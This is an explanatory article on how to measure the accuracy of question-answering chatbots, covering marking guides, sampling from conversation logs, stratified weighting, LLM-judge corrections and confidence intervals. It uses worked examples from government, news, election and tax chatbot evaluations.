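It is better to mark this answer false than incomplete. It would be true for some owners, but it isn't true in general, and the chatbot stated it without any condition. The answer is relevant. Without the retrieved passages, we can't tell whether it was grounded, but that makes no difference to the user, who may well give the house away, report nothing, and later receive a bill.

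The hardest of the three to mark is the answer to a pensioner who mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the heating payment had to be repaid. The reply began with an unqualified no. But people have to repay the winter fuel payment if their total taxable income is over £35,000, and someone with this pension and £3,000 in rental income would be over that threshold. However, the chatbot then suggested checking whether income was above the threshold and linked to the right guidance.

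Everything in this answer is true for a pensioner with no other income. If the pensioner also has £3,000 in rental income, the first line is false, though the rest of the answer makes it possible to find that out. LITRG worries that people will read the first line and stop. No answer can fully protect a reader who ignores most of it, but the chatbot could have avoided this problem by opening with "No, as long as your total income is below £35,000." A rater should mark the answer incomplete because its "no" lacks the income condition, and record the fault as less serious than the one about the house.

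The chatbot got one of these three answers right, or two if minor faults don't count. Neither score is an estimate of its accuracy, because LITRG picked the examples to illustrate a point. LITRG found accuracy below 90% in its test overall, but it stresses that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) cites a report in *The Times* that the tax expert Dan Neidle had also found misleading answers, on capital gains tax and on who qualifies for tax-free childcare. The chatbot may do worse on tax than on most subjects because so many tax rules have exceptions.

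### Unclear questions

The pensioner's message didn't say whether there was any other income, and the answer depends on that. The chatbot could have asked, or it could have covered both cases in one reply. Covering every case saves the user a message and works well when there are only two or three. When an applicant asks "how many points do I have?" without giving any scores, there are far too many cases to cover, so the right reply is a clarifying question.

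A clarifying question can be a wrong answer. If an applicant asks for the closing date without naming a programme, and all programmes close on the same day, a chatbot that asks which programme wastes the applicant's time. Raters can count a clarifying question as correct if the missing fact could change the answer and the user hasn't already supplied it, and as a failure otherwise. If they counted every clarifying question as correct, a chatbot could score well by asking for details and never answering.

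Organisations differ on whether a chatbot should ask clarifying questions. In its web pilot, the Government Digital Service found that GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how users had phrased their questions, so it let the chatbot ask for clarification. AFAS wanted a correct answer in the first response. Taken literally, that requirement makes every clarifying question a failure. It may suit AFAS, where support staff use the chatbot and can rephrase a question, but with the public it would reward guessing over asking.

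Nguyen-Duc and colleagues attribute many of MARAUS's wrong answers to vague or inaccurate wording by users. It is reasonable to count such an answer as the chatbot's error if a competent admission officer who saw the same conversation would have noticed the problem. If an applicant asks whether 25 points is enough without naming a degree, any officer would ask which degree, so a chatbot that replies "yes" has made an error. If the applicant has 25 points but types 26, nobody could notice, so a reply that is right for 26 points is correct. By this test, most errors that follow from vague wording count against the chatbot, but many that follow from inaccurate wording don't.

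Some questions, though, are noticeably inaccurate because they assume something false. An applicant may ask for last year's cut-off score in medicine at a university that doesn't teach medicine. Magesh and colleagues included 22 questions of this kind. In one, the user asked for a case showing that pedestrians can face theft charges for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels. The researchers considered it ideal to point out the mistake and cite an authority, but they also accepted a refusal if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. In every other category, they counted a refusal as incomplete.

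### Different questions, different mistakes

Lassche and colleagues worked out what "correct" meant at AFAS by studying how the support staff judged answers. They went through about 500 chatbot answers that staff had accepted or rejected, with a short reason for each rejection, and one of the researchers spent a day beside an employee with 12 years' experience. From this they drew three requirements, which they call truthfulness, relatedness and completeness.

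They ranked truthfulness above completeness, reasoning that a customer who gets an incomplete answer can ask a follow-up question, while a false answer can do harm. That reasoning holds only if customers can tell that something is missing. A customer who asks for five steps and gets three may notice, but someone who has never heard that tax law treats a gift as a sale has no reason to ask about it.

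They also found that the likely mistakes depend on the type of question. They identified seven types from roughly 300 messages: error messages, yes-or-no questions, requests for instructions, questions about causes, tasks such as writing an email, requests for general information, and messages with no clear purpose, such as "I just ate a sandwich". An answer about an error message may explain the wrong error, such as code 403 when the user saw 404. Instructions may mention a button that doesn't exist. General information may be right for most customers but wrong for a nursing organisation, which is subject to different laws.

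When an admissions chatbot gives a closing date, the rater looks it up. For a calculated score, the rater has to redo the calculation, and a correct explanation of the bonus rules doesn't make up for a wrong total. A prediction that an applicant will probably get into a programme isn't wrong just because the applicant later fails to get in. The rater should ask whether the prediction was reasonable given the scores available on the day it was made. When somebody asks which major would suit an introvert, no official document contains the answer, but the rater can still check whether the reply's statements about each programme are correct and whether they have anything to do with being an introvert.

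Even when the tests for a wrong answer are defined separately, raters may mix them. The AFAS staff were supposed to rate truthfulness alone, but Lassche and colleagues noticed that relatedness and completeness also influenced their star ratings. If a marking form has room for only one score, raters will probably lower it for anything they dislike about the answer.

### Partly correct answers

Raters who have to choose between "correct" and "wrong" need a rule for answers that are partly right. The telecommunications company Ericsson allowed a third mark for these when it tested a chatbot that answered engineers' questions about building, testing and releasing software. In *Developing a Llama-Based Chatbot for CI/CD Question Answering*, Chaudhary, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024) collected 72 questions with reference answers from the company's documents and internal messages, then compared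 the chatbot's replies with them.

A reply was correct if it left out nothing in the reference answer and added nothing to it. It was incorrect if it had no content in common with the reference answer, and partly correct in all other cases. There were 44 correct replies, 19 partly correct ones and 9 incorrect ones. Of the 19, 11 only lacked something, 3 only added something and 5 did both. Depending on where one draws the line, the same 72 replies give any of these scores:

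| What counts as correct | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies only | 44 | 61.1% |
| Correct replies, and those that only added something | 47 | 65.3% |
| Correct replies, and those that only lacked something | 55 | 76.4% |
| Everything except incorrect replies | 63 | 87.5% |

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the chatbot gave useful answers to 87% of the questions, but that figure is too high. By their own description, the 11 replies whose only fault was an omission left out vital information. They also counted a reply as incorrect only if it shared nothing with the reference, so a reply that got the first step right and invented the next three would count as partly correct.

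The definition of a correct reply is also too harsh because it counts a true and helpful sentence against the chatbot if the reference answer doesn't contain it. The 3 replies that differed from the reference only by adding something could be correct or incorrect, depending on whether the additions were true. A fair score for answers an engineer could rely on is therefore between 61% and 65%. The chatbot used Llama 2, a small and now very old model, so the score no longer matters much, but the 26-point gap between the strictest and most lenient readings could arise with any model.

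A finer rating scale still requires a decision about which ratings count as correct. In one set of 154 answers at AFAS, staff gave five stars to 82, four to 16, three to 19, two to 5 and one to 32. The share of correct answers is 53% if only five-star answers count, 64% if four-star answers count too, and 76% if three-star answers are also included. Staff chose which answers to rate, so none of these figures is the chatbot's accuracy. About three quarters of the ratings were either one or five stars, which suggests that staff found most answers easy to judge.

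### How serious a mistake is

A partly correct answer may be harmless or disastrous, so some evaluators grade mistakes by their consequences. The largest example is the EBU and BBC study. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers drew the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not pick them to trip up the assistants. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

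Reviewers rated each answer on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, slant added by the assistant, and whether there was enough context for a non-expert. For each criterion they reported no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader, while "significant issues" meant "significant inaccuracies that could materially mislead the reader". Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind.

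The headline of the EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the misrepresentation at 45% of the time. This uses "misrepresent" too broadly, because the 45% can include answers that are true and complete but lack a link, so it is not the share of false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including those that gave no sources at all. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20% of answers, and significant gaps in context affected 14%.

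On the question about factual accuracy alone, 1,364 of the four assistants' answers had no issues, 840 had some, 464 had significant ones and 41 were marked "don't know". So the assistants were accurate 50% of the time if any inaccuracy counts as a failure, and 81% if only a materially misleading one does. As with Ericsson, the choice of which inaccuracies count as failures changes the measured accuracy more than most improvements to a chatbot would.

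To help the journalists apply the scale in the same way, the organisers gave them written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" for every criterion. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked whether every significant issue had clear evidence behind it and was in the right category. They compared similar cases and consulted the journalist or the central team where necessary, before the central team did a further check. This process should have removed many unjustified complaints, but it would have been less likely to catch mistakes that the journalists had missed, because the checks concentrated on answers with a significant issue. If anything, the true share of answers with significant problems may be higher than 45%.

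"Materially mislead" is a sensible threshold for news, which people mostly read to be informed. People use an admissions or tax chatbot to decide what to do, so severity should depend on what happens if they act on the answer. Giving the wrong year for the university's founding misleads an applicant but doesn't affect their application, whereas an applicant may miss out on a place if an answer omits the certificate.

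### A short marking guide

These cases suggest the following instructions for a rater checking an admissions chatbot.

1. Read the conversation up to and including the answer. Use the official rules in force on the day of the answer as the reference, even if the chatbot had an older document.
2. Decide what the user needed to know. If a missing fact could change the answer, accept a clarifying question or a reply that covers each case. If the question assumes something false, the reply should correct it.
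3. Mark the answer false if any statement in it was untrue that day. Redo every calculation. Don't blame the chatbot for a user's slip that a competent officer could not have noticed.
4. Mark it incomplete if it lacks a condition or exception that could change what this user does. A "yes" or "no" that depends on a condition needs the condition beside it. True additions are not errors.
5. Mark it irrelevant if it doesn't deal with the question.
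6. Count the answer as correct only if none of these marks applies. Put refusals in a category of their own.
7. Call a fault serious if a user who read the whole answer and acted on it could lose money, a place or a legal right. Call other faults minor.
8. After giving the verdict, compare the answer with the passages that the search retrieved, and record whether they support it. This helps the people who repair the chatbot and doesn't change the score.
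9. Report the number of answers in each category along with the percentage, so that readers who would draw the line elsewhere can work out their own.

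## Which conversations are checked

Even with a good marking guide, raters can measure accuracy only for the answers they read. Whether the result also holds for the rest of the log depends on how those answers were chosen. For example, raters will probably find many more wrong answers among 200 that users complained about than among 200 picked at random from the same log.

### Finding faults and estimating a rate

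The same sample of conversations rarely suits both repairing a chatbot and publishing an accuracy figure. People repairing a chatbot want to see as many different mistakes as possible, and reading correct answers is mostly a waste of their time. But an accuracy figure depends on how common mistakes are, so the people measuring it have to read correct and wrong answers in the proportions in which users receive them.

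Dropbox takes separate samples to track quality and to find faults in Dash, its assistant for finding and answering questions about work documents. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes software that continuously samples live conversations and has an LLM score them, so that staff can see whether quality is falling. The team also read low-scoring answers and found faults that invented test questions had often missed, such as failed searches in rare file formats. Those answers made good test cases for the next version, but the share of them that were wrong would not measure Dash's overall accuracy, because the team chose them for their low scores.

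*Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, a consultant's notes on testing chatbots, recommends starting with this kind of fault-finding. The team in its example ran a workplace chatbot that helps managers by asking employees for feedback on their colleagues. The team began with the conversations in which users said they had no feedback. Those were a sensible place to look for problems, but the team could not learn from them how many of the other conversations had gone well.

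There are five common ways to choose what raters read.

| What raters read | What it can estimate | Which way it errs | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log | Accuracy over the period logged | Neither way, unless the log has gaps | Small logs |
| A random sample | The same, less precisely | Neither way on average, with the same exception | Publishing an accuracy figure |
| Complaints and low ratings | A minimum number of wrong answers | Too many errors as a rate, too few as a count | Finding faults that users notice |
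| Answers flagged by software | How often the flags are right | Too many errors as a rate, too few as a count | Finding many faults quickly |
| Questions the testers wrote | Accuracy on those questions | Either way | Testing before launch, and covering rare or risky questions |

### The whole log or a random part

Reading every conversation, as the MARAUS raters seem to have done, removes any doubt about selection bias, but it soon becomes impractical as the number of conversations grows. At one minute per question and answer, reading all 23,838 from GOV.UK Chat's web pilot would have taken about 400 hours.

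Software numbers every answer and picks a random sample of, say, 400. If raters instead read the first 400 answers from a Monday morning, they would miss people who write at night, who may ask different things.

The sample also has to be drawn in the same unit that the accuracy figure counts. In the invented log of five applicants above, 3 of the 20 answers contained a mistake, or 15%. If a team tried to save time by checking one random answer from each conversation, it would find mistakes in only 11% of the answers it checked, on average. An answer in a conversation of seven would have a one-in-seven chance of being checked, while the answer to an applicant who asked only one question would always be checked. The team can correct for this by weighting each checked answer by the number of answers in its conversation.

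A random sample often misses rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is about the certificate for priority points, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The chatbot could get that question wrong every time without the raters noticing, and the accuracy figure would still be about right, since so few people ask it.

### Users who complain and users who leave

User ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers using a coding assistant clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

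Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are unlikely to be typical. For example, a chatbot might give 10,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong. If 10% of the users who get a wrong answer click thumbs-down, and 1% of those who get a correct answer click thumbs-up, there will be 80 negative ratings and 92 positive ones. Only 53% of the ratings are positive, although 92% of the answers are correct. The negative ratings also identify only 80 of the 800 errors, and these will tend to be errors that users can spot, such as a broken link or a reply about the wrong programme. An applicant who receives last year's deadline in a confident, polite answer may well click thumbs-up.

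*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed LLM whose raw feedback suggested a quality of 34%, while a corrected estimate was 83%. The corrected figure came from a statistical model, so it wasn't checked by hand either. Raw feedback can also be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 76% of the ratings in a set of feedback on Anthropic's Claude from October 2024 were thumbs-up. That study warns against comparing rates in the feedback data with rates in general traffic, since users choose whether to rate.

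Grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic's ratings by its share of the whole log helps if applicants asking about scholarships rate answers more often than those asking about tuition. But it works only if, within each topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers, which is unlikely. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore tried a more elaborate model on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as correct and simulating users who rated some kinds of answer more than others. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best model was wrong by 4 to 13, and it needed outside information about how often users click each button. An error of 13 points is too large to tell a good admissions chatbot from a bad one, so reading a few hundred randomly chosen answers would be better.

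Some users leave after a bad answer, and even checking every answer in the log doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose 1,000 applicants have four questions each. The chatbot answers all four questions correctly for 800 of them. The other 200 get a wrong first answer and leave. The log then contains 3,400 answers, of which 200 (about 6%) are wrong, but a fifth of the applicants got only a wrong answer. Counting first answers separately shows the problem, because 20% of those are wrong.

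Users who keep trying after a wrong answer can instead make the measured accuracy too low. An applicant who asks one question in three different ways and gets three wrong answers adds three errors to the log.

### How to weight a stratified sample

A stratified sample lets a team look for faults and estimate their rate at the same time. The team divides the log into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. In this example, the groups come from a screen, which is software that flags suspicious answers. The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat with software of this kind, which flags possible safety and quality problems for human review.

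1. Decide which answers the figure should describe, and count them. Here there are 10,000.
2. Run the screen over all of them. It flags 1,000 and leaves 9,000 unflagged.
3. Draw 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers at random. Mix them before giving them to the raters, who might be harsher if they could see the flags.
4. Calculate the error rate in each group. The raters find 80 of the 200 flagged answers wrong (40%) and 6 of the 200 unflagged ones (3%).
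5. Multiply each rate by the size of its group. This gives an estimated 400 wrong answers among the 1,000 flagged and 270 among the 9,000 unflagged.
6. Add these and divide by the size of the log. The error rate is 670 ÷ 10,000, or 6.7%, and accuracy is 93.3%.

In one line, with each group's share of the log as its weight:

error rate = (0.1 × 40%) + (0.9 × 3%) = 6.7%

Pooling the two samples would give 86 wrong answers out of 400, or 21.5%. That is more than three times too high, because flagged answers make up half of what the raters read but only a tenth of the log. Each flagged answer in the sample represents 5 answers in the log, and each unflagged one represents 45.

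The raters found 194 of the 200 unflagged answers they checked to be fine. Even so, an estimated 270 of the 670 errors are in unflagged answers, so the screen misses 40% of all wrong answers. If the raters had read only flagged answers, they could have estimated the 400 errors there but would have had no information about the 9,000 unflagged answers. They could then have said only that the overall error rate was between 4% and 94%.

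The errors a screen misses may also differ in kind from those it flags. A screen that compares each answer with the retrieved passages will pass "31 July" if that date appears in last year's notice and the notice is what was retrieved. A team that reads only flagged answers could fix every error it finds without learning that its documents are out of date.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimate depends on random selection. Without it, the 400 verdicts would establish only that at least 86 answers are wrong and at least 314 are right, so the error rate could be anywhere between 0.9% and 96.9%. Random selection within each group makes 6.7% a reasonable estimate. The groups don't have to predict accuracy well. Choi and colleagues sorted answers by the LLM's stated confidence, which was often far too high, and still recovered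 its true accuracy.

The stratified sample contains 86 wrong answers, whereas a plain random sample of 400 would contain about 27. This gives the people repairing the chatbot three times as many examples of errors and makes the accuracy figure slightly more precise. If the only goal were a precise accuracy figure, the best split would be roughly 100 flagged answers and 300 unflagged.

Teams should be cautious about checking fewer of the answers that software scores highly. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems for which people had already marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. For one system, the highest-scoring group of answers had almost perfect automatic scores, so a rule based on those scores cut the hand checks there from 25 to 5, even though the evidence supported only 77% of the answers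 in that group. The rule increased the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far estimates fall from the truth, by 72% compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size. The same rule helped with 13 of the 19 systems, but a team can't know beforehand whether it will help with theirs.

Checking the same number of conversations from every group can also be a mistake when some groups are very small. With 200 hand checks, Choi and colleagues found a typical error of 4.6 percentage points when they sampled equally from each group, and 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling as the starting point, and it is a good default unless the checker is also looking for faults.

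### Automatic verdicts on the whole log

An LLM, called a judge, can also mark every answer in the log as correct or wrong. The judge makes mistakes, so its pass rate isn't an accuracy figure, but it can supplement a small hand-checked sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two ways to combine the pass rate with the hand-checked sample.

One, known as PPI++, starts from the raters' verdicts and adjusts for an unrepresentative draw:

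accuracy = raters' pass rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate in the rest of the log − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose raters pass 91% of a random sample, while the judge passes 94% of that sample and 96% of the other answers. The sample was apparently a little harder than the log as a whole, so the estimate rises by the 2-point difference between the judge's pass rates, multiplied by *λ*, the weight given to the judge. If *λ* is 0.5, the estimate rises from 91% to 92%. A team estimates *λ* from the answers that both the raters and the judge have marked, and when it is 0 the estimate depends only on the raters.

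This method works only if the sample is random, the raters are right, and the judge marks both sets of answers in the same way. The judge doesn't have to be accurate. If it is always too lenient by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the error. When few answers are checked by hand, *λ* is uncertain and can make the estimate worse.

The other method works backwards from the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

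accuracy = (judge's pass rate + *r* − 1) ÷ (*c* + *r* − 1)

Here *c* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *r* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If *c* is 95%, *r* is 70% and the judge passes 90% of the logged answers, then accuracy is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or 92%.

Raters have to measure *c* and *r* on some answers, and the formula works only if the same rates hold for the rest, which they often don't. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one judge's value of *c* + *r* − 1 was 0.38 for answers from one model but only 0.09 for answers from another. Since the formula divides by this number, an error of one point in the pass rate would shift the second model's estimated accuracy by about 11 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that a judge's error rates for one AI agent can't in general be used for another. A university that updates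 its chatbot's model should therefore measure *c* and *r* again.

A judge's error rates can also vary within one log. The judge may be good at checking a tuition fee but bad at adding up bonus points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes grouping answers by how confident the judge is and estimating the error rates separately for each group.

An automatic judge's measured precision depends on which answers it is tested on. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a judge given one set of instructions had a precision of 67% on 81 hard cases and 96% on a representative sample (23 of 24 verdicts correct). A team that tested this judge only on hard cases would think it much less precise than it was on ordinary traffic.

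Choi and colleagues found that the error-rate method rarely reduced the number of human verdicts needed. They had eight models judge one another's answers on a large multiple-choice benchmark and calculated how many human verdicts each pairing would need. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer than having people read a random sample, and none did on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human verdicts as reading the answers directly. Most of the judges usually marked correct answers as correct, but several also marked many wrong answers as correct.

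Liu and colleagues found that sorting answers into ten groups by the judge's score captured most of the benefit. After that, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. It therefore makes sense for a university to use the judge to sort the log and have people read some answers from every group. The arithmetic is also much easier to explain to an admissions office than a linear correction.

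### Languages, peaks and repeated questions

A team can also choose the strata itself, dividing the log by language, date or subject. This is useful when an average would hide a group that the chatbot serves badly. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models the same questions in English and Spanish about voting in ten American states. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

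Averaging the two gives 63%, which would be the overall accuracy if half the questions were in Spanish. If one question in ten were in Spanish, the right average would be 69%. Neither figure is much use to a Spanish speaker, so de la Fuente and colleagues are right to report the languages separately. A random sample of 400 answers from a log that is 2% Spanish would contain about eight Spanish answers, far too few to reveal a gap like this. Raters would have to draw extra Spanish answers and then weight them back down to 2% when calculating overall accuracy.

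Choosing which dates to sample also needs care. If the MARAUS team had read 50 answers a day instead of all of them, it would have read 28% of the answers from its quietest day and 6% from its busiest. Weighting each day's results by its traffic corrects this imbalance, but no weighting can make up for months that nobody sampled. Applicants may ask mostly about scores and deadlines in July, while new students may ask about dormitories and timetables in October, so accuracy measured in July is a poor guide to accuracy in October.

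Repeated questions waste the raters' time. If a third of the log is one question about tuition, about 133 answers in a random sample of 400 will be replies to it. A team can put that question in its own group, read 30 of the answers, and still count the group as a third of the log when calculating accuracy. Reading just one wouldn't be enough, because the chatbot may not always answer the question the same way.

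Raters can spend the hours this saves on rare questions with serious consequences. If 50 answers in the log are about the priority certificate, raters can read all 50. They count for only 0.5% of the total, so they barely affect the published accuracy, but the university learns whether its chatbot is causing those applicants to lose a place.

### What privacy rules take away

Organisations often remove personal details from a log before anyone reads it. This protects users but can remove details the answer depends on. Suppose an applicant writes, "I'm from Quang Tri and I have 24 points, is that enough for civil engineering?" If software deletes the place name, a rater can't work out the regional bonus and so can't tell whether the reply was right.

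Skipping answers because raters lack the details to check them biases the result. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 answers involve a personal calculation, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. The true error rate is 7.2%, but raters who skip every personal calculation will report 4%.

Replacing each detail with the fact needed to judge the answer is better than deleting it. For example, "Quang Tri" would become the name of its bonus category. Where that isn't possible, a few authorised staff could check a sample before the details are removed, and the published figure should be accompanied by the number of answers nobody could judge.

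Some teams decide not to read any conversations. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* describes a trial of an AI agent that analyses patients' genomes.

The 2026 paper reports that 11 participants had 111 conversations with the agent and submitted feedback 96 times. To protect the participants' privacy, the researchers didn't open the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the ones without feedback were outside the study or were cases that participants had failed to report.

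Time limits on storage can also distort a log. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them. In a log like that, users who chose to give ratings would make up a larger share of the older conversations than of the recent ones.

### Questions the testers wrote

Testers who write their own questions don't need a log of users' conversations. They can test a chatbot before launch, prepare the right answers in advance, and include rare questions that no user has asked yet. Outsiders usually have no other choice, since companies don't let them read private conversations.

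The score depends on the testers' choices. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials to make their questions realistic. But 8 of the 15 ordinary questions for each state concerned that state's own rules or recent changes to them, and the researchers chose the states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute. Both choices probably made the questions harder than those most voters ask. On the other hand, each question was clear and had no earlier conversation, whereas real voters leave things out and ask follow-ups. The researchers say that their results reflect higher-risk conditions and don't estimate typical performance nationwide.

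In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the logistics of voting in the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. With differences that large, how often voters got a wrong answer depends on how many used each chatbot, as well as on what they asked, so the 14% doesn't measure it.

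Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is serious because a safeguard can be part of the website rather than the model. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a trial that Anthropic announced in 2024, in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up directing users to TurboVote, a voter information site. A test through the developer interface would not show that pop-up. Meta made a similar complaint about Proof News' test that year, calling it "meaningless" because it used developer interfaces.

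But the objection doesn't establish that Claude's real error rate was lower. Wang and colleagues found that chat interfaces scored slightly worse than developer interfaces on average, so the product can also be less accurate than the test suggests. The best test is to put the same questions through both, and the nonprofit replied with evidence of that kind. If the web results were comparable, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions the nonprofit repeated on the web and whether they included the ones Claude got wrong.

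A test run on the public website can still differ from ordinary use. States United's *AI and Elections* put the same voting questions to AI platforms under three conditions, including a private browsing window and an account with a browsing history, because a platform may treat users differently in each. The product can also change during a test. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of one study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election questions asked in private windows and gave only links.

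A university testing its own chatbot can avoid most of these problems by typing its questions into the public page, in the words applicants use, and recording the date and software version. It should label these exchanges in the log so that they can be left out of the next random sample of applicants' questions.

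## How precise an accuracy figure is, and when a daily change is real

In 2025, Canada's federal auditors asked Charlie, the tax chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website, six questions, and it answered two accurately. Other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, 2025). The version of Charlie they tested followed fixed rules and didn't write its own replies (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie'*, reported that the chatbot had given the wrong answer 66% of the time. But one more correct answer would have raised Charlie's score from 33% to 50%, so luck could account for much of the result.

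### How far luck can move a percentage

Suppose a chatbot gets 92% of all questions right. Raters who check 400 random answers will usually find slightly more or slightly fewer than 368 correct, depending on which answers they happen to draw. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of an accuracy figure is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the accuracy as a fraction and *n* is the number of answers checked. For 92% accuracy and 400 answers, it is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) = 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

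The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, here from 89.3% to 94.7%. If a team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

This simple interval works badly for small samples. For five correct answers out of six, it runs from 54% to an impossible 113%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A good replacement is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. Its two limits, with *z* = 1.96, are:

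(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson interval is roughly 10% to 70% for Charlie and 44% to 97% for the other tools. These overlap, so Charlie may have been no worse. The overlap doesn't settle the matter by itself, but a direct comparison is no more conclusive. Charlie's results must have differed from the other tools' on at least three of the six questions. If there were exactly three, Charlie was wrong and the others right on all of them, and luck would produce a result that one-sided one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way.

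### What six questions can show

The test is still strong evidence against a high accuracy. If Charlie had been 90% accurate on questions like these, it would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of getting two or fewer right. Nardi reports that the agency told Parliament Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had at one time been 70%. At that accuracy, the chance would have been 7%, so the test casts doubt on the agency's figure but doesn't rule it out.

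These calculations treat the six questions as a random sample of what users ask, but the auditors wrote them, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, later told a parliamentary committee that Charlie contained only general information on personal income tax and had a hard time with business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. If few users asked about business taxes, Charlie may have done better in practice than in the test. Still, a small sample was enough to find that the chatbot was poorly equipped to help a business owner, which was worth knowing.

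meadowlakeNOW reports that Hogan also called Charlie "a little more accurate" than the agency's call-centre staff. This compared Charlie's 33% with the 17% accuracy the auditors found when they phoned with general questions about individual taxes. But staff were 56% accurate on benefits and 54% on business taxes. If the three subjects are weighted equally, as they were in the test of Charlie, the staff were 42% accurate, ahead of the chatbot. Charlie was asked only six questions, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which was more accurate.

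In November 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency upgraded its chatbot, Charlie, to a generative version, which it said had been about 90% accurate in testing before release. It added, correctly, that nobody could determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. A random sample would be enough to estimate Charlie's accuracy in real use, although iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) took the agency's statement to mean that confirming it would require reading every interaction. If raters checked 1,000 random answers and found 900 correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 88% to 92%.

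### The size of the log hardly matters

The Canada Revenue Agency was already running a beta version of a generative chatbot before it upgraded Charlie. The beta answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025, according to the agency's briefing notes, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). A random sample of 1,000 answers can represent that many, though it may seem too small. Wayne Long, the secretary of state for the agency, raised a similar doubt about the auditors' 167 test calls to its staff, objecting that the agency receives 30 million calls a year, according to *Secretary of State for CRA pushes back against auditor general's findings* (Morrison, 2025).

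Precision depends on how many answers raters check, and hardly at all on what share of the log they check. Sampling *n* answers from a log of *N* multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*). This factor is 0.97 for 400 answers out of 6,079 and practically 1 for 400 out of 30 million, so the standard error is only about 3% smaller for the smaller log.

Long had a better point about what the auditors asked. Their 167 calls covered only general questions, which make up about 20% of the agency's calls. The 17% comes from a smaller group, the 50 calls about individual taxes, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*. Fifty calls give a wide interval, about 9% to 30%, but even 30% would be a terrible result.

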